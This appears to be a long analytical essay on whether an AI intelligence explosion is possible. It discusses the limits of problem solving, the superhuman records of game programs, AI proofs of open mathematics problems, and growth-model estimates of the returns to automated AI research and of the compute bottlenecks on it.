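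The philosopher J. R. Lucas thought people were exempt from this limit. *Criticisms of intelligence explosion*, a collection of objections with replies, quotes his argument that for any consistent machine there is a formula it can't prove but we can see is true. But we can see this only if we know the machine's rules are consistent, and people have no infallible way of knowing that. In practice the limit matters little, because programmers can often prove that a particular program stops. In 2024 an online collaboration determined which of the simple machines with five internal states stop. A more intelligent system could settle many more cases, though never all of them.

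Other problems have solutions that take too long to find. A salesman who wants the shortest round trip through 20 cities has about 6 × 10<sup>16</sup> routes to choose from, and with 60 cities there are nearly as many routes as atoms in the observable universe. There are much better methods than listing every route, but nobody has found one that stays fast in the hardest cases, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. If each extra city doubles the work, even a computer a million times faster can handle only 20 more cities. Deutsch himself says that many of these problems would take longer than the age of the universe.

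However, a route doesn't have to be perfect. Good programs find routes within a few percent of the shortest even for many thousands of cities, so a superintelligence could shorten those routes by at most a few percent. Approximation doesn't help break a code, because a nearly correct key is usually as useless as a random one. If a code has no hidden weakness, a superintelligent attacker would do better to trick someone into revealing the key.

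Chaos limits prediction in a similar way. Tiny errors in measuring today's weather grow until they spoil the forecast. If the errors double every two days, measurements a thousand times more accurate extend the forecast by only about 20 days. A more intelligent forecaster starts from the same imperfect measurements as everyone else. Forecasters partly deal with this by running many slightly different simulations and reporting probabilities. People can also prepare for weather they can't predict, for instance by building flood defences.

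Finally, the necessary information may not exist. If someone burns the only copy of a letter and nobody remembers what it said, no amount of intelligence will recover the words. But existing data often contain more than people have extracted. AlphaFold predicted the shapes of proteins largely from genetic sequences biologists already had. Where the data are missing, a good researcher can choose a better experiment, though the experiment still takes time.

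The physical limits Thorstad mentions may be very distant. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) accepts that growth will level off but says this could happen many orders of magnitude above the starting point. We can't infer from such limits whether people are already close to the best possible performance on a particular task.

### Chess, draughts and Go

Games provide the best measurements because the rules are fixed and anyone can count the wins. In 2007, after 18 years of work, Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues proved that draughts (checkers) is a draw if neither side makes a mistake. The best human player, Marion Tinsley, had lost only a handful of games in about 40 years, so even a perfect player could not have beaten him often.

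In chess the gap is larger. The rating system devised by the physicist Arpad Elo predicts a player's score from the difference between two ratings. The formula for the share of the points that player A should take from player B is

1 / (1 + 10<sup>(B's rating − A's rating)/400</sup>)

Magnus Carlsen's highest rating was 2,882, and the best chess programs have ratings of around 3,600. With a difference of 718, Carlsen should score about 1.6 percent against them, or about three draws and 97 losses in 100 games. This is a rough estimate, because the programs get their ratings mainly by playing one another.

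Chess computers first beat the best humans through speed. According to Edge's *HUMANS*, Garry Kasparov considered perhaps three moves a second, on the energy of a light bulb. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat him in 1997, examined about 200 million positions a second. By 2009, a program on a mobile phone could play at grandmaster level while examining fewer than 20,000 positions a second. That was a ten-thousandth of Deep Blue's rate, so the program must have evaluated positions much better. In Vinge's terms, chess programs became superhuman in the quality of their play as well as its speed.

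The best chess programs are far stronger than the best humans, but they may now be close to perfect play. When they play each other from the normal starting position, nearly every game is a draw, so organisers make them start from unbalanced positions. If a perfect player scored 55 percent against today's best program, its rating would be only 35 points higher. How far a program can outperform humans also depends on the starting position. A grandmaster who started with an extra queen should beat any program in a slow game.

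Go players measure differences in strength with handicap stones, which the weaker player puts on the board before the game begins. In January 2018 the program Fine Art gave two stones to Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, and still won. Two stones is a big advantage between professionals, but nobody thinks a program could give Ke Jie nine stones and win.

Go also shows that a system can be far better than people on average and still lose to someone who knows its weaknesses. Researchers trained a program to find flaws in KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, and it found a way of surrounding groups of stones that KataGo misjudged. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a good amateur, learned the technique and won 14 of 15 games against a program like KataGo, with no computer help during play.

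### What a better score is worth

The same progress can look steady, accelerating or slowing, depending on the rating scale. Suppose a chess program gains 100 rating points a year and always plays an opponent rated 2,000.

| Year | Program's rating | Points won for each point lost | Share of the points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | 1.0 | 50% |
| 1 | 2,100 | 1.8 | 64% |
| 2 | 2,200 | 3.2 | 76% |
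| 3 | 2,300 | 5.6 | 85% |
| 4 | 2,400 | 10.0 | 91% |

The rating rises in a straight line, the ratio of points won to points lost grows exponentially, and the share of points won rises more and more slowly. This is because the Elo scale is *logarithmic*, meaning that adding a fixed amount to the rating multiplies the ratio by a fixed factor. Epoch AI's ECI has the same property, so people who disagree about whether AI progress is linear or exponential may only be using different measures. A change in speed is more informative, because if the program began to gain 200 points a year, it would be improving faster than before by any of these measures.

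None of the columns measures what the improvement is worth. An essay on the economics blog Noahpinion points out that a technology usually has to reach some threshold of usefulness before adopting it makes economic sense. It then raises productivity very rapidly in the part of the economy that adopts it, and the gain is soon complete. A translation program that makes a serious mistake on every page may be worthless to a law firm, while one that makes a serious mistake every thousand pages could replace most of the firm's translators. Improving it further, to one mistake every million pages, might add very little value.

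In a contest, a small advantage can bring a large gain. If two trading firms compete for the same bargains, the one that values them slightly more accurately may take most of the profit. So even when a task leaves little room to improve on human performance, a machine that reaches the limit can gain a lot.

### Forecasting and persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that computers far surpass people at chess but think few real tasks are like that. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially when those people work in teams with simple software. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own interests. Their reason is that some of the error comes from the world's unpredictability rather than from human limitations.

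Forecasters often measure error with the *Brier score*, the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose the available evidence supports a 70 percent chance that a government will fall. A perfect forecaster says 70 percent and can expect a score of 0.21, while someone who says 60 percent can expect 0.22. The ten-point error makes the score only slightly worse because most of the score comes from uncertainty that neither forecaster can remove.

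The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a forecasting contest between AI models and people. In October 2025 it reported average scores, adjusted for question difficulty, of 0.081 for superforecasters, who have excellent track records, and 0.101 for the best AI model. Lower scores are better, and answering 50 percent every time would score 0.25. If the models kept improving at the same rate, they would catch up around the end of 2026. Those scores predate GPT-6 Astra, so the gap may already have closed, but Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction fails only if AI moves well ahead of superforecasters.

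Human experts' forecasts certainly leave some room for improvement. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that superforecasters gave only a 10 percent chance that AI would solve another Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2026, and a proof appeared in November. One surprise doesn't show that 10 percent was unreasonable. Someone inside the company doing the work could also have forecast this much better just by knowing how the work was going. An AI that could gather scattered information quickly might beat human forecasters without being any better at weighing evidence.

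The evidence on persuasion is less favourable to Narayanan and Kapoor. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. It is clearly possible to do better than trained humans on those tasks.

That doesn't quite settle the original prediction. Giving to charity costs money, but many donors are glad to have given, so it isn't clearly against their interests. A threefold improvement can also leave most people unmoved. If a canvasser persuaded 3 people in 100 and an AI persuaded 9, the other 91 would have refused both. But a campaign could run the AI in millions of conversations at once, while it would struggle to hire enough good canvassers, so a modest advantage in each conversation might matter a lot.

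### Open problems in mathematics

Mathematics is where AI has most clearly gone beyond tasks that people had already solved. It caught up quickly on Tier 4, the hardest level of FrontierMath. When Epoch AI launched the level in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 percent of its 50 problems. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a corrected set of 43, and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch AI declared the level saturated. But the people who set the problems already knew the answers, so even a perfect score can't measure how far AI has passed mathematicians.

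Problems that nobody has solved are a better test, provided they really are unsolved. The mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a website of more than a thousand problems posed by Paul Erdős. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of them, but the model had found existing solutions in papers that Bloom didn't know about. Many of the remaining problems had received little attention, so solving one didn't necessarily mean doing better than experts who had tried. According to Understanding AI, an OpenAI model resolved a better-known Erdős conjecture in May 2026, about how often the same distance can occur between points.

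The Navier-Stokes problem is much harder. The Navier-Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the question is whether a smooth flow can break down, with its speed becoming infinite in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents an AI-generated proof that it can. In the solution, a vortex shrinks and spins faster and faster while its total energy stays finite. A smooth external force acts on the fluid, which the official problem allows, according to Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?*

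OpenAI produced this proof, which Patel says took 88 hours, using about 10,000 copies of an unreleased model. The copies generated roughly 130 billion tokens on the problem, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*. At Chan and colleagues' rate of 500,000 tokens per researcher-day, that is about 260,000 researcher-days, or roughly a thousand years of work for one person. The rate comes from AI research and may be far off for mathematics, but the estimate suggests that the model's success depended heavily on the amount of work as well as its quality.

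The proof has passed a computer check but has not yet been formally accepted. OpenAI translated it into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) says this gives mathematicians confidence that it is correct. Anyone can repeat the check, as The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* points out, but the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prize, has to decide whether the result meets its criteria. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The institute therefore can't award the prize before late 2028, and OpenAI has said it won't claim it.

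On 20 November 2026 the mathematicians Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster announced a stronger result, in which the flow breaks down with no outside force. Less than a week later, Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster* reported that they had not yet released a numerical certificate that the proof depends on. Until they do, OpenAI's weaker result has better support.

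On the same day, Alpöge released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof with Claude. A valid Lean proof can still prove the wrong statement or depend on an extra assumption. CzechCrunch's *Geniální matematik to udělal znovu* says people had recently found these faults in some of OpenAI's Lean proofs. So volunteers used two independent tools to compare Alpöge's theorem with the standard statement, and ran the proof through several separate checkers. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) announced a day later that both the statement and the proof were correct. According to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Clay Institute hasn't decided whether to award the prize, and its president says the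 rules date from before AI.

These results show that people working with AI, and in OpenAI's case a system working largely on its own, can solve mathematical problems that experts had failed to solve for decades. It is less clear that AI has ideas people couldn't have. OpenAI began work on Navier-Stokes after hearing rumours that Alpöge and Buckmaster had solved a related problem. Buckmaster has questioned whether OpenAI used directions from their unpublished work, which OpenAI denies. The two men's earlier result, about a simpler set of fluid equations, contained significant AI input but extended an approach that other mathematicians had developed, as Terence Tao (2026) explained. On the day Alpöge published, another mathematician announced a 900-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis by Alessandro Maria Masullo, written without AI. Mathematicians are still checking it, but if it is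 right, at least one person could solve the problem unaided.

OpenAI's work on Yang-Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, also looks more like the result of extra labour than of a superior kind of problem solving. In November a committee of physicists chosen by OpenAI accepted a proof of the first half of this Millennium Prize problem. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* says the proof builds on techniques Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten, who helped to write the official problem, believes ten researchers like Balaban would have finished the proof by the 1990s. He guesses that the other half is "pretty far off", because there is no similar work for an AI to build on.

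The world didn't have ten Balabans, so an AI that can supply them is valuable even if each copy is no deeper than a good mathematician. The proofs are less useful as explanations. Alpöge says that Claude "far outpaced" him and that he doesn't fully understand parts of the argument. Hindustan Times quotes the Oxford mathematician James Maynard as saying that mathematicians really wanted to know why the Riemann hypothesis was true. Alpöge expects that most of his argument will prove unnecessary once someone finds a simpler route. If people find that route and understand it, Deutsch's view will have passed a hard test, though the explanation will have come after the machine's proof.

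## Whether gains compound: the mathematics and the estimates

Even if problem solving can go far above the human level, AI could take a very long time to get there. The pace depends on how much extra research each improvement in AI makes possible and how much extra research the next improvement takes. Economists usually model this with an equation that Charles Jones proposed in 1995 to describe technological progress in general.

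### The growth model

Applied to AI, the equation describes A, the efficiency of the software. When A doubles, a developer needs half as much computing power to get the same performance. If L is the amount of research labour, the speed at which A rises is

dA/dt = δ · L<sup>λ</sup> · A<sup>1−β</sup>

δ sets the overall pace. λ (lambda) allows for researchers duplicating one another's work. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress, and if it is 0.6, they make about 1.5 times as much. β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, the same researchers' annual percentage gain falls by about 29 percent each time A doubles.

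With a fixed human workforce, any β above zero makes progress slow down. If β is 0.5, each doubling of A takes 1.4 times as long as the last. A technology can improve exponentially only if the number of people working on it keeps growing.

AI changes this because better software enlarges the workforce. Suppose AI does all the research, and a company has a fixed amount of computing power, C, for running its AI researchers. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many of them, so L = C · A. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

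dA/dt = δ · C<sup>λ</sup> · A<sup>1+λ−β</sup>

Each doubling of A now multiplies the percentage growth rate by 2<sup>λ</sup>, because the workforce is larger, and divides it by 2<sup>β</sup>, because new ideas are harder to find. Growth therefore accelerates only if λ is larger than β, meaning that the returns ratio, λ/β, is above 1.

Here are three cases with λ = 0.6. The times are multiples of however long the first doubling takes.

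| | β = 0.5 | β = 0.6 | β = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns ratio, λ/β | 1.2 | 1 | 0.86 |
| Length of each doubling compared with the last | 0.93 | 1 | 1.07 |
| Time for ten doublings | 7.5 | 10 | 13.9 |
| Time for infinitely many doublings | 15 | never finishes | never finishes |

With β at 0.5, the doublings shorten so quickly that all of them together take only about 15 times as long as the first. If the first takes six months, A becomes infinite after about seven and a half years. This is a finite-time singularity, meaning that A passes every finite level before a fixed date. Almost nobody expects the real quantity to do this, but the equation could still describe a large part of the rise.

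The three cases end very differently, but the times they take for their first ten doublings, which multiply efficiency about a thousandfold, differ by less than a factor of two. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, say that a thousandfold increase in effective compute (computing power multiplied by software efficiency) has recently been enough for an improvement like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. So how soon the first such improvement comes may depend less on the ratio than on how fast AI research is going when AI takes it over.

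Davidson and his co-authors expect a speed-up at that moment whatever happens afterwards. If efficiency triples every year, ten doublings take a little over six years. If automation cut the first doubling to one month, ten doublings would take about 14 months even with β at 0.7, where the feedback loop weakens over time. A ratio below 1 rules out runaway growth from software alone, but it still allows a year of extremely fast progress.

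The original papers use the letter r for different quantities. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses it for the exponent, 1+λ−β, while Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses it for a version of the ratio, λ/β. The two are easy to confuse because growth accelerates when either is above 1, but their values otherwise differ. When λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, the exponent is 1.1 and the ratio is 1.2. The ratio alone also doesn't determine how sharply growth accelerates. If λ were 1 and β were 0.83, the ratio would again be 1.2, but each doubling would take 0.89 times as long as the previous one, compared with 0.93 times in the first example.

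### Efficiency is not intelligence

In the model, the same chips come to run more AI researchers, but the researchers don't become cleverer. Ord therefore describes it as a model of an efficiency explosion, or a labour explosion, rather than an intelligence explosion. Economists have good reason to model efficiency, since a developer can measure how much computing power a fixed job takes, whereas intelligence has no agreed unit.

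Ord thinks the model gives something like a lower bound, because AI researchers could also choose to work on making AI more intelligent. But the model could also be too optimistic, since it assumes that enough poor researchers can replace a good one. Tadepalli, an economist at the research organisation GovAI, gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. If the standard model were right, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford. That seems false for coming up with the most important ideas, although it may be roughly true for running experiments and fixing code.

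An infinite value can also mean less than it seems to. Suppose a system's score is the average number of tasks it completes per mistake. At 99 percent accuracy the score is 100, at 99.9 percent it is 1,000, and at 100 percent it is infinite, even though the system has only stopped making mistakes on those tasks. Ord says METR's time horizon, which measures how long a task AI can complete, is somewhat like this. If it went to infinity, AI would be perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the test but might still be poor at learning on the job or having original ideas.

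### Generation time

Jones's equation treats progress as continuous, so an improvement begins to help as soon as someone makes it. But a company has to design, train and deploy the next system before that system can contribute. Ord calls the time this cycle takes the *generation time*, and his main result is that a singularity depends on it.

In 1985 the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff published the same series that Yudkowsky later used in his argument about speed. In it, computers double in speed after two years, then one year, then half a year, and so on, so the intervals add up to four years.

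Now suppose that no doubling can take less than a month, perhaps because the researchers have to wait for new hardware. The first five doublings take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and every later one takes a month. After four years, when Solomonoff's computers would have become infinitely fast, the computers in this case are only 64 times as fast as at the start. They never become infinitely fast, but their speed increases about 4,000-fold in each year after that.

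Ord proves that a loop made of separate steps reaches a singularity if and only if generation times shrink fast enough for infinitely many generations to fit in a finite time, and capability eventually passes every level. Each improvement can be small, and improvements can even shrink over time, as long as their sum grows without limit.

As a result, a loop without a singularity can be far more explosive in practice than a loop with one. Suppose the generation times are one year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on. These times shrink towards zero, but their sum grows without limit, so there is no singularity however large the improvements are. Ord considers a loop like this in which each step multiplies A by 2<sup>A</sup>. If A starts at 1, it has 620 digits after a little over two years. His other loop has generation times that shrink very slightly faster, as 1/n<sup>1.01</sup>,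 and adds only 1/n to A at step n. This loop has a singularity, but if the first step takes a year, the singularity arrives after about a century.

Growth can eventually overtake any exponential without ever becoming infinite. Suppose each generation of AI takes one month, and the gain is 10 percent in the first month, 20 percent in the second, and 10 percentage points more each month after that. In the twelfth month the gain is 120 percent, and the total has risen 310-fold since the start. The growth rate keeps rising, so the total eventually passes any exponential, but it is finite on every date. In Jones's equation with AI labour, any growth faster than exponential leads to a singularity. Ord thinks that when improvement comes in separate generations, growth that is faster than exponential but never infinite is the normal case.

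He thinks generation times are very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI can redesign its scaffold, the software that surrounds the model, in seconds. Designing a better main training run takes months, and replacing today's most advanced chip-printing machines could take decades. Short loops such as scaffold redesign improve only a small part of what makes AI good at research, so they would soon run out of improvements if nothing else changed.

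On this basis, Ord describes one plausible course in which progress is exponential at a human pace, accelerates as AI shortens the loop, settles into a much faster exponential when the loop can't get any shorter, and finally levels off. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) also includes the delay in its equations, and allows for part of each gain being lost during development.

Ord's result makes an infinite intelligence explosion less likely, but it is little reassurance about a large finite one. Even a constant tenfold speed-up would produce ten years of progress in one year, the pace Christiano has suggested.

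### Measuring the returns

Researchers usually estimate the returns ratio by comparing two growth rates. If a technology has improved by a steady percentage every year while the research effort behind it kept growing, the extra effort must have just offset the growing difficulty. In Jones's equation, λ/β then equals the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of research effort, which is the number of times efficiency doubled for each doubling of effort.

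The best-known data on the rising difficulty of finding new ideas come from the economists Nick Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, whose 2020 paper *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* covers industries from farming to computer chips. According to EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, they found that doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years now takes 18 times as much research input as in 1971. They measured that input in "effective" researchers, which the OECD explains as research spending divided by scientists' wages.

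An 18-fold increase in research is a little more than four doublings. Transistor counts doubled about twenty times over about four decades, or roughly 5 times for each doubling of research. Davidson and colleagues also get about five doublings of computing power per dollar for each doubling of research on hardware. Ideas about chips have become much harder to find, so β is above zero, but this ratio is far above the threshold, even though people often cite the 18-fold increase as part of Thorstad's argument against an intelligence explosion. Chips didn't set off an explosion because, as Yudkowsky argued, faster chips didn't make the engineers think faster.

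The figure of 5 is probably too high for research by AI, because the spending includes laboratories and equipment as well as thinking. Chips may also get harder to improve near the physical limits Thorstad mentions.

In 2024, Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho estimated the returns to research in several areas of AI software. Davidson and colleagues report these estimates as 0.8 to 3.5 doublings of efficiency for each doubling of research input. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson use evidence of this kind to argue that the feedback from automated research could overcome diminishing returns. They assume that AI can already do all of the research.

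Davidson and Thomas Houlden then adjusted the estimate to 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, partly to include improvements in AI other than efficiency. Based on estimates like this, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill give about a 50 percent chance that software alone would sustain accelerating progress. They raise this to about 75 percent if AI also designs better chips, and about 90 percent if AI and robots also build the factories. These percentages leave out regulation, war and other human obstacles. The loops that involve hardware are also much slower than the software loop.

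In 2026 Davidson, Houlden, Basil Halperin and Anton Korinek worked out when several feedback loops together produce accelerating growth. For example, better software might bring in revenue that pays for more chips. Suppose growth accelerates when the loops' combined strength exceeds 1. If the software loop has a strength of 0.7 and the loops through revenue add 0.4, the total of 1.1 is enough, although neither part would be enough alone.

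### Whether the loop is strong enough now

These estimates assume that AI does all the research. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain itself while people still do part of the work.

They multiply three quantities, and progress accelerates by itself if the product is above 1. The first is the return to research, which they put at 1 because software efficiency and research effort both seem to have tripled each year. The second is how much each extra point on Epoch AI's index, the ECI, adds to research effort, and nobody has measured this well. The third is how much a gain in efficiency raises a model's ECI score. They put this at 6.5, which means doubling efficiency adds about four and a half points.

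The loop reaches the threshold if each extra point adds at least 1/6.5, or about 15 percent, to research effort. At that rate, the four and a half points from one doubling of efficiency roughly double research effort, so the next doubling takes about as long as the last. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so the loop would have reached the threshold if switching to the newer model had made Anthropic's research 15 percent more productive.

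Cunningham and colleagues then estimate how much each point has raised productivity. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI sped up engineers. In 2026, staff at Anthropic reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Spread evenly over the 16 points, that gain is 9 percent per point, well below 15 percent. The economists think the staff's figure is very likely an overestimate, which would make the loop even weaker.

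But the gain per point may have risen recently, which an average over 16 points wouldn't show. Suppose productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four. The average gain would still be 9 percent per point, but each of the last four points would have added about 19 percent. Cunningham and colleagues also think the value of a point is probably increasing, so their calculation is better evidence about the past year or two than about the next one.

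The first quantity is uncertain too. The paper's figure of 1 for the return to research relies on an estimate that efficiency in the main stage of training triples each year, but the paper also cites Anson Ho's estimate that the efficiency of the whole development process rises tenfold each year. With everything else unchanged, Ho's figure would raise the return to 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7 percent, so 9 percent would be enough. When an earlier version of the paper appeared in July, two of its co-authors wrote in a note for METR (2026) that the calibration was "very loose" and that they couldn't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

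Naam, a science-fiction writer who has also forecast energy technology, is more pessimistic about the loop. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he calculates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, while the figures Cunningham and colleagues use imply that it would have to be less than twice as strong. Naam adds that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be the next to do so.

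In November 2026, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas published a post called *Are we approaching an intelligence explosion?* According to Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, they find that AI progress has accelerated, but each unit of progress has cost more research money than the last. They also estimate a model of self-improvement and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely.

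The rising cost matters to the AI business because companies can't increase their spending forever. It is weaker evidence about automated research, for the same reason as the 18-fold figure for chips. Companies now fund progress mostly with money from investors and customers, but in an intelligence explosion the improved AI would do much of the extra research.

### Efficiency and capability as separate limits

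Tadepalli's model drops the assumption that more copies of an AI can make up for any lack of ability. It divides AI research into many tasks, only some of which AI can do at a given time. *Capability* is the share of tasks AI can do, and *efficiency* is how much work it does on those tasks with a given amount of computing power. The tasks depend on one another, so extra work on some can only partly make up for too little on the rest.

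Suppose AI can do half the tasks and its labour is practically free, so human researchers can concentrate on the other half. With Tadepalli's value for how easily one task can substitute for another, research output can be at most about six times what the humans would produce alone. If AI can do 90 percent of the tasks, the limit is about 370 times. The tasks left to humans therefore limit the gains from improving efficiency alone. Improving capability alone doesn't work either, because it spreads the same amount of AI labour over more tasks.

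A software explosion in this model requires both returns to exceed 1. AI never has to automate everything, as long as the human share of the work keeps shrinking fast enough. Tadepalli estimates how fast it shrinks by combining METR's time horizon, which has doubled every four to seven months, with data on how long different research tasks take people. He gets a return of 3.45 for capability, with a 95 percent range of 0.60 to 8.22, and 1.07 for efficiency, with a range of 0.45 to 2.52.

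Both central estimates are above the threshold, though the one for efficiency is only just above it. When he drew random values from the ranges of all the inputs, 49 percent of cases led to an explosion. The model leaves out the possibility that a shortage of computing power for training or experiments delays progress, so this figure is not quite a forecast. The model also uses task length to measure difficulty, but a long, routine job may be easier to automate than a short decision about which experiment to run.

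| Estimate | What it compares | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Software efficiency and research input, in several areas of AI | Varies by area | 0.8 to 3.5 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Improvements in AI software and the thinking that goes into them | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Training efficiency and total research effort | 1 | None given |
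| Tadepalli | Efficiency of AI labour and research effort | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

### Why the estimates disagree

The central values in the table are all very close to 1. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because several of the calculations use the same few measurements of software progress. With values this close to 1, a small error could also switch the prediction between acceleration and slowing down.

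The largest source of uncertainty is how fast software is improving. Hans Gundlach and colleagues estimate that training efficiency rises 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for the largest ones. Cunningham and colleagues use threefold, and Ho estimates tenfold. If research effort triples every year, these figures give ratios of about 0.4, 0.8, 1 and 2.1. Tadepalli finds that learning the true rate would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while learning everything else would remove 24 percent. When his random draws are sorted by the speed of efficiency progress, an explosion occurs in none of the slowest fifth and 85 percent of the fastest fifth.

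Some of these figures differ because narrow measures count only the main stage of training, while broad ones also include later training, better data and techniques for using the finished model. The broad measure is probably more relevant to how much work AI researchers could do, but it is harder to estimate because developers have published little about the computing power behind models released since 2024.

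Gundlach's results strengthen the concern that growing computing power produced some of the progress credited to software, since new methods seem to help large models more than small ones. But researchers may have found methods that suit large models because they were building large models. With a fixed supply of chips, they might have looked for other kinds of improvement.

Research effort is just as hard to measure. Staff numbers at leading companies have grown two- to threefold a year, and the world's supply of AI chips about 3.3-fold. How to weight these two growth rates depends on how much companies spend on staff and chips, which they don't publish. In July 2026 OpenAI said that the share of its research computing used by AI for coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. If that work already makes up a large part of research, effort is growing much faster than threefold a year, and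 the return is lower than 1 unless software progress has sped up to match.

All these estimates also assume that returns will stay roughly the same, which historical data cannot guarantee. Davidson and colleagues think software could improve by about 13 orders of magnitude, or more than 40 doublings, before it reached physical limits. Individual parts have much less room to improve. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed. And if AI improves only one stage of training, the other stages soon account for most of the cost. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect AI progress to come in "growth spurts", in which AI quickly improves the parts it is good at, and then progress slows until the other parts improve.

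For this reason, Ord thinks a ratio above 1 over some period is only limited evidence of an explosion. He recommends also tracking whether the ratio is rising or falling and how far generation times can shrink, and suggests that governments could require companies to report those times. Cunningham and colleagues want companies to publish what they spend on researchers, experiments and running AI for research, and how much computing power their recent models took to train. They also propose a cheap survey asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice as many researchers, with twice as much computing power, and with both.

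## What could slow the loop: compute, experiments and time

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas, and some tests take months. If a company suddenly had a million capable AI researchers but no more chips, its progress would depend on how far extra thinking could make up for the experiments it couldn't run.

### When part of the work can't go faster

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a job helps less and less as the other parts come to take up most of the time. If a share s of the work stays as slow as before and the rest goes k times as fast, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

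1 / (s + (1 − s)/k)

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, including 20 spent waiting for experiments. If AI does everything else ten times as fast, the project takes 28 days, which is about 3.6 times as fast. If AI does everything else instantly, the project still takes 20 days, so it can never go more than five times as fast.

Amdahl's law assumes that the project will always need the same experiments. Researchers with more time to think might manage without some of them. Economists measure how readily one input can replace another with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ (sigma). A common formula for the research output Y from computing power C and labour L is

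Y = (a·C<sup>ρ</sup> + (1−a)·L<sup>ρ</sup>)<sup>1/ρ</sup>

Here a is the weight on computing power, and ρ (rho) determines the elasticity, σ = 1/(1−ρ). Suppose the two inputs have equal weights (a = 0.5) and the company starts with one unit of each, which gives an output of 1. The table shows how output changes as labour grows while computing power stays at 1.

| ρ | σ | Output with 100 times the labour | Output with 10,000 times the labour | Output with unlimited labour |
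|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.98 | 2.00 | 2 |
| −0.25 | 0.8 | 5.3 | 10.9 | 16 |
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 100 | no limit |
| 0.5 | 2 | 30 | 2,550 | no limit |

The first row is the same as Amdahl's law for a project that spends half its time waiting. When ρ is 0, the formula becomes the square root of C × L.

Inputs are *complements* if σ is below 1 and *substitutes* if it is above 1. Cars and drivers are complements, for example, because a taxi firm with one car soon runs out of uses for extra drivers. When inputs are complements, adding labour alone can't produce endless acceleration, but it could still produce a large speed-up. In the second row, research effort can rise more than tenfold without extra chips.

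### More code and more research

The same formula helps explain how using AI to write code affects researchers' output. Anthropic reported that its contributors each added eight times as much code a day to its software in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. To estimate how much more research that represents, Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI doesn't help with the other half.

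If every project needed code and other work in fixed proportions, the amount of code could at most have doubled, because even instant coding would only double the time people have for other work. So researchers must be using some of the extra code in place of other work, or writing code they don't need. If σ, the elasticity of substitution between code and other work, is 1, then eight times the code with the same amount of other work produces √8, or about 2.8, times as much research.

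Kwa found that this answer hardly changes for other plausible values of σ. If code and other work are fairly strong complements, AI must have sped up coding at least 23-fold to produce so much code, and that would also have freed a lot of time for other work.

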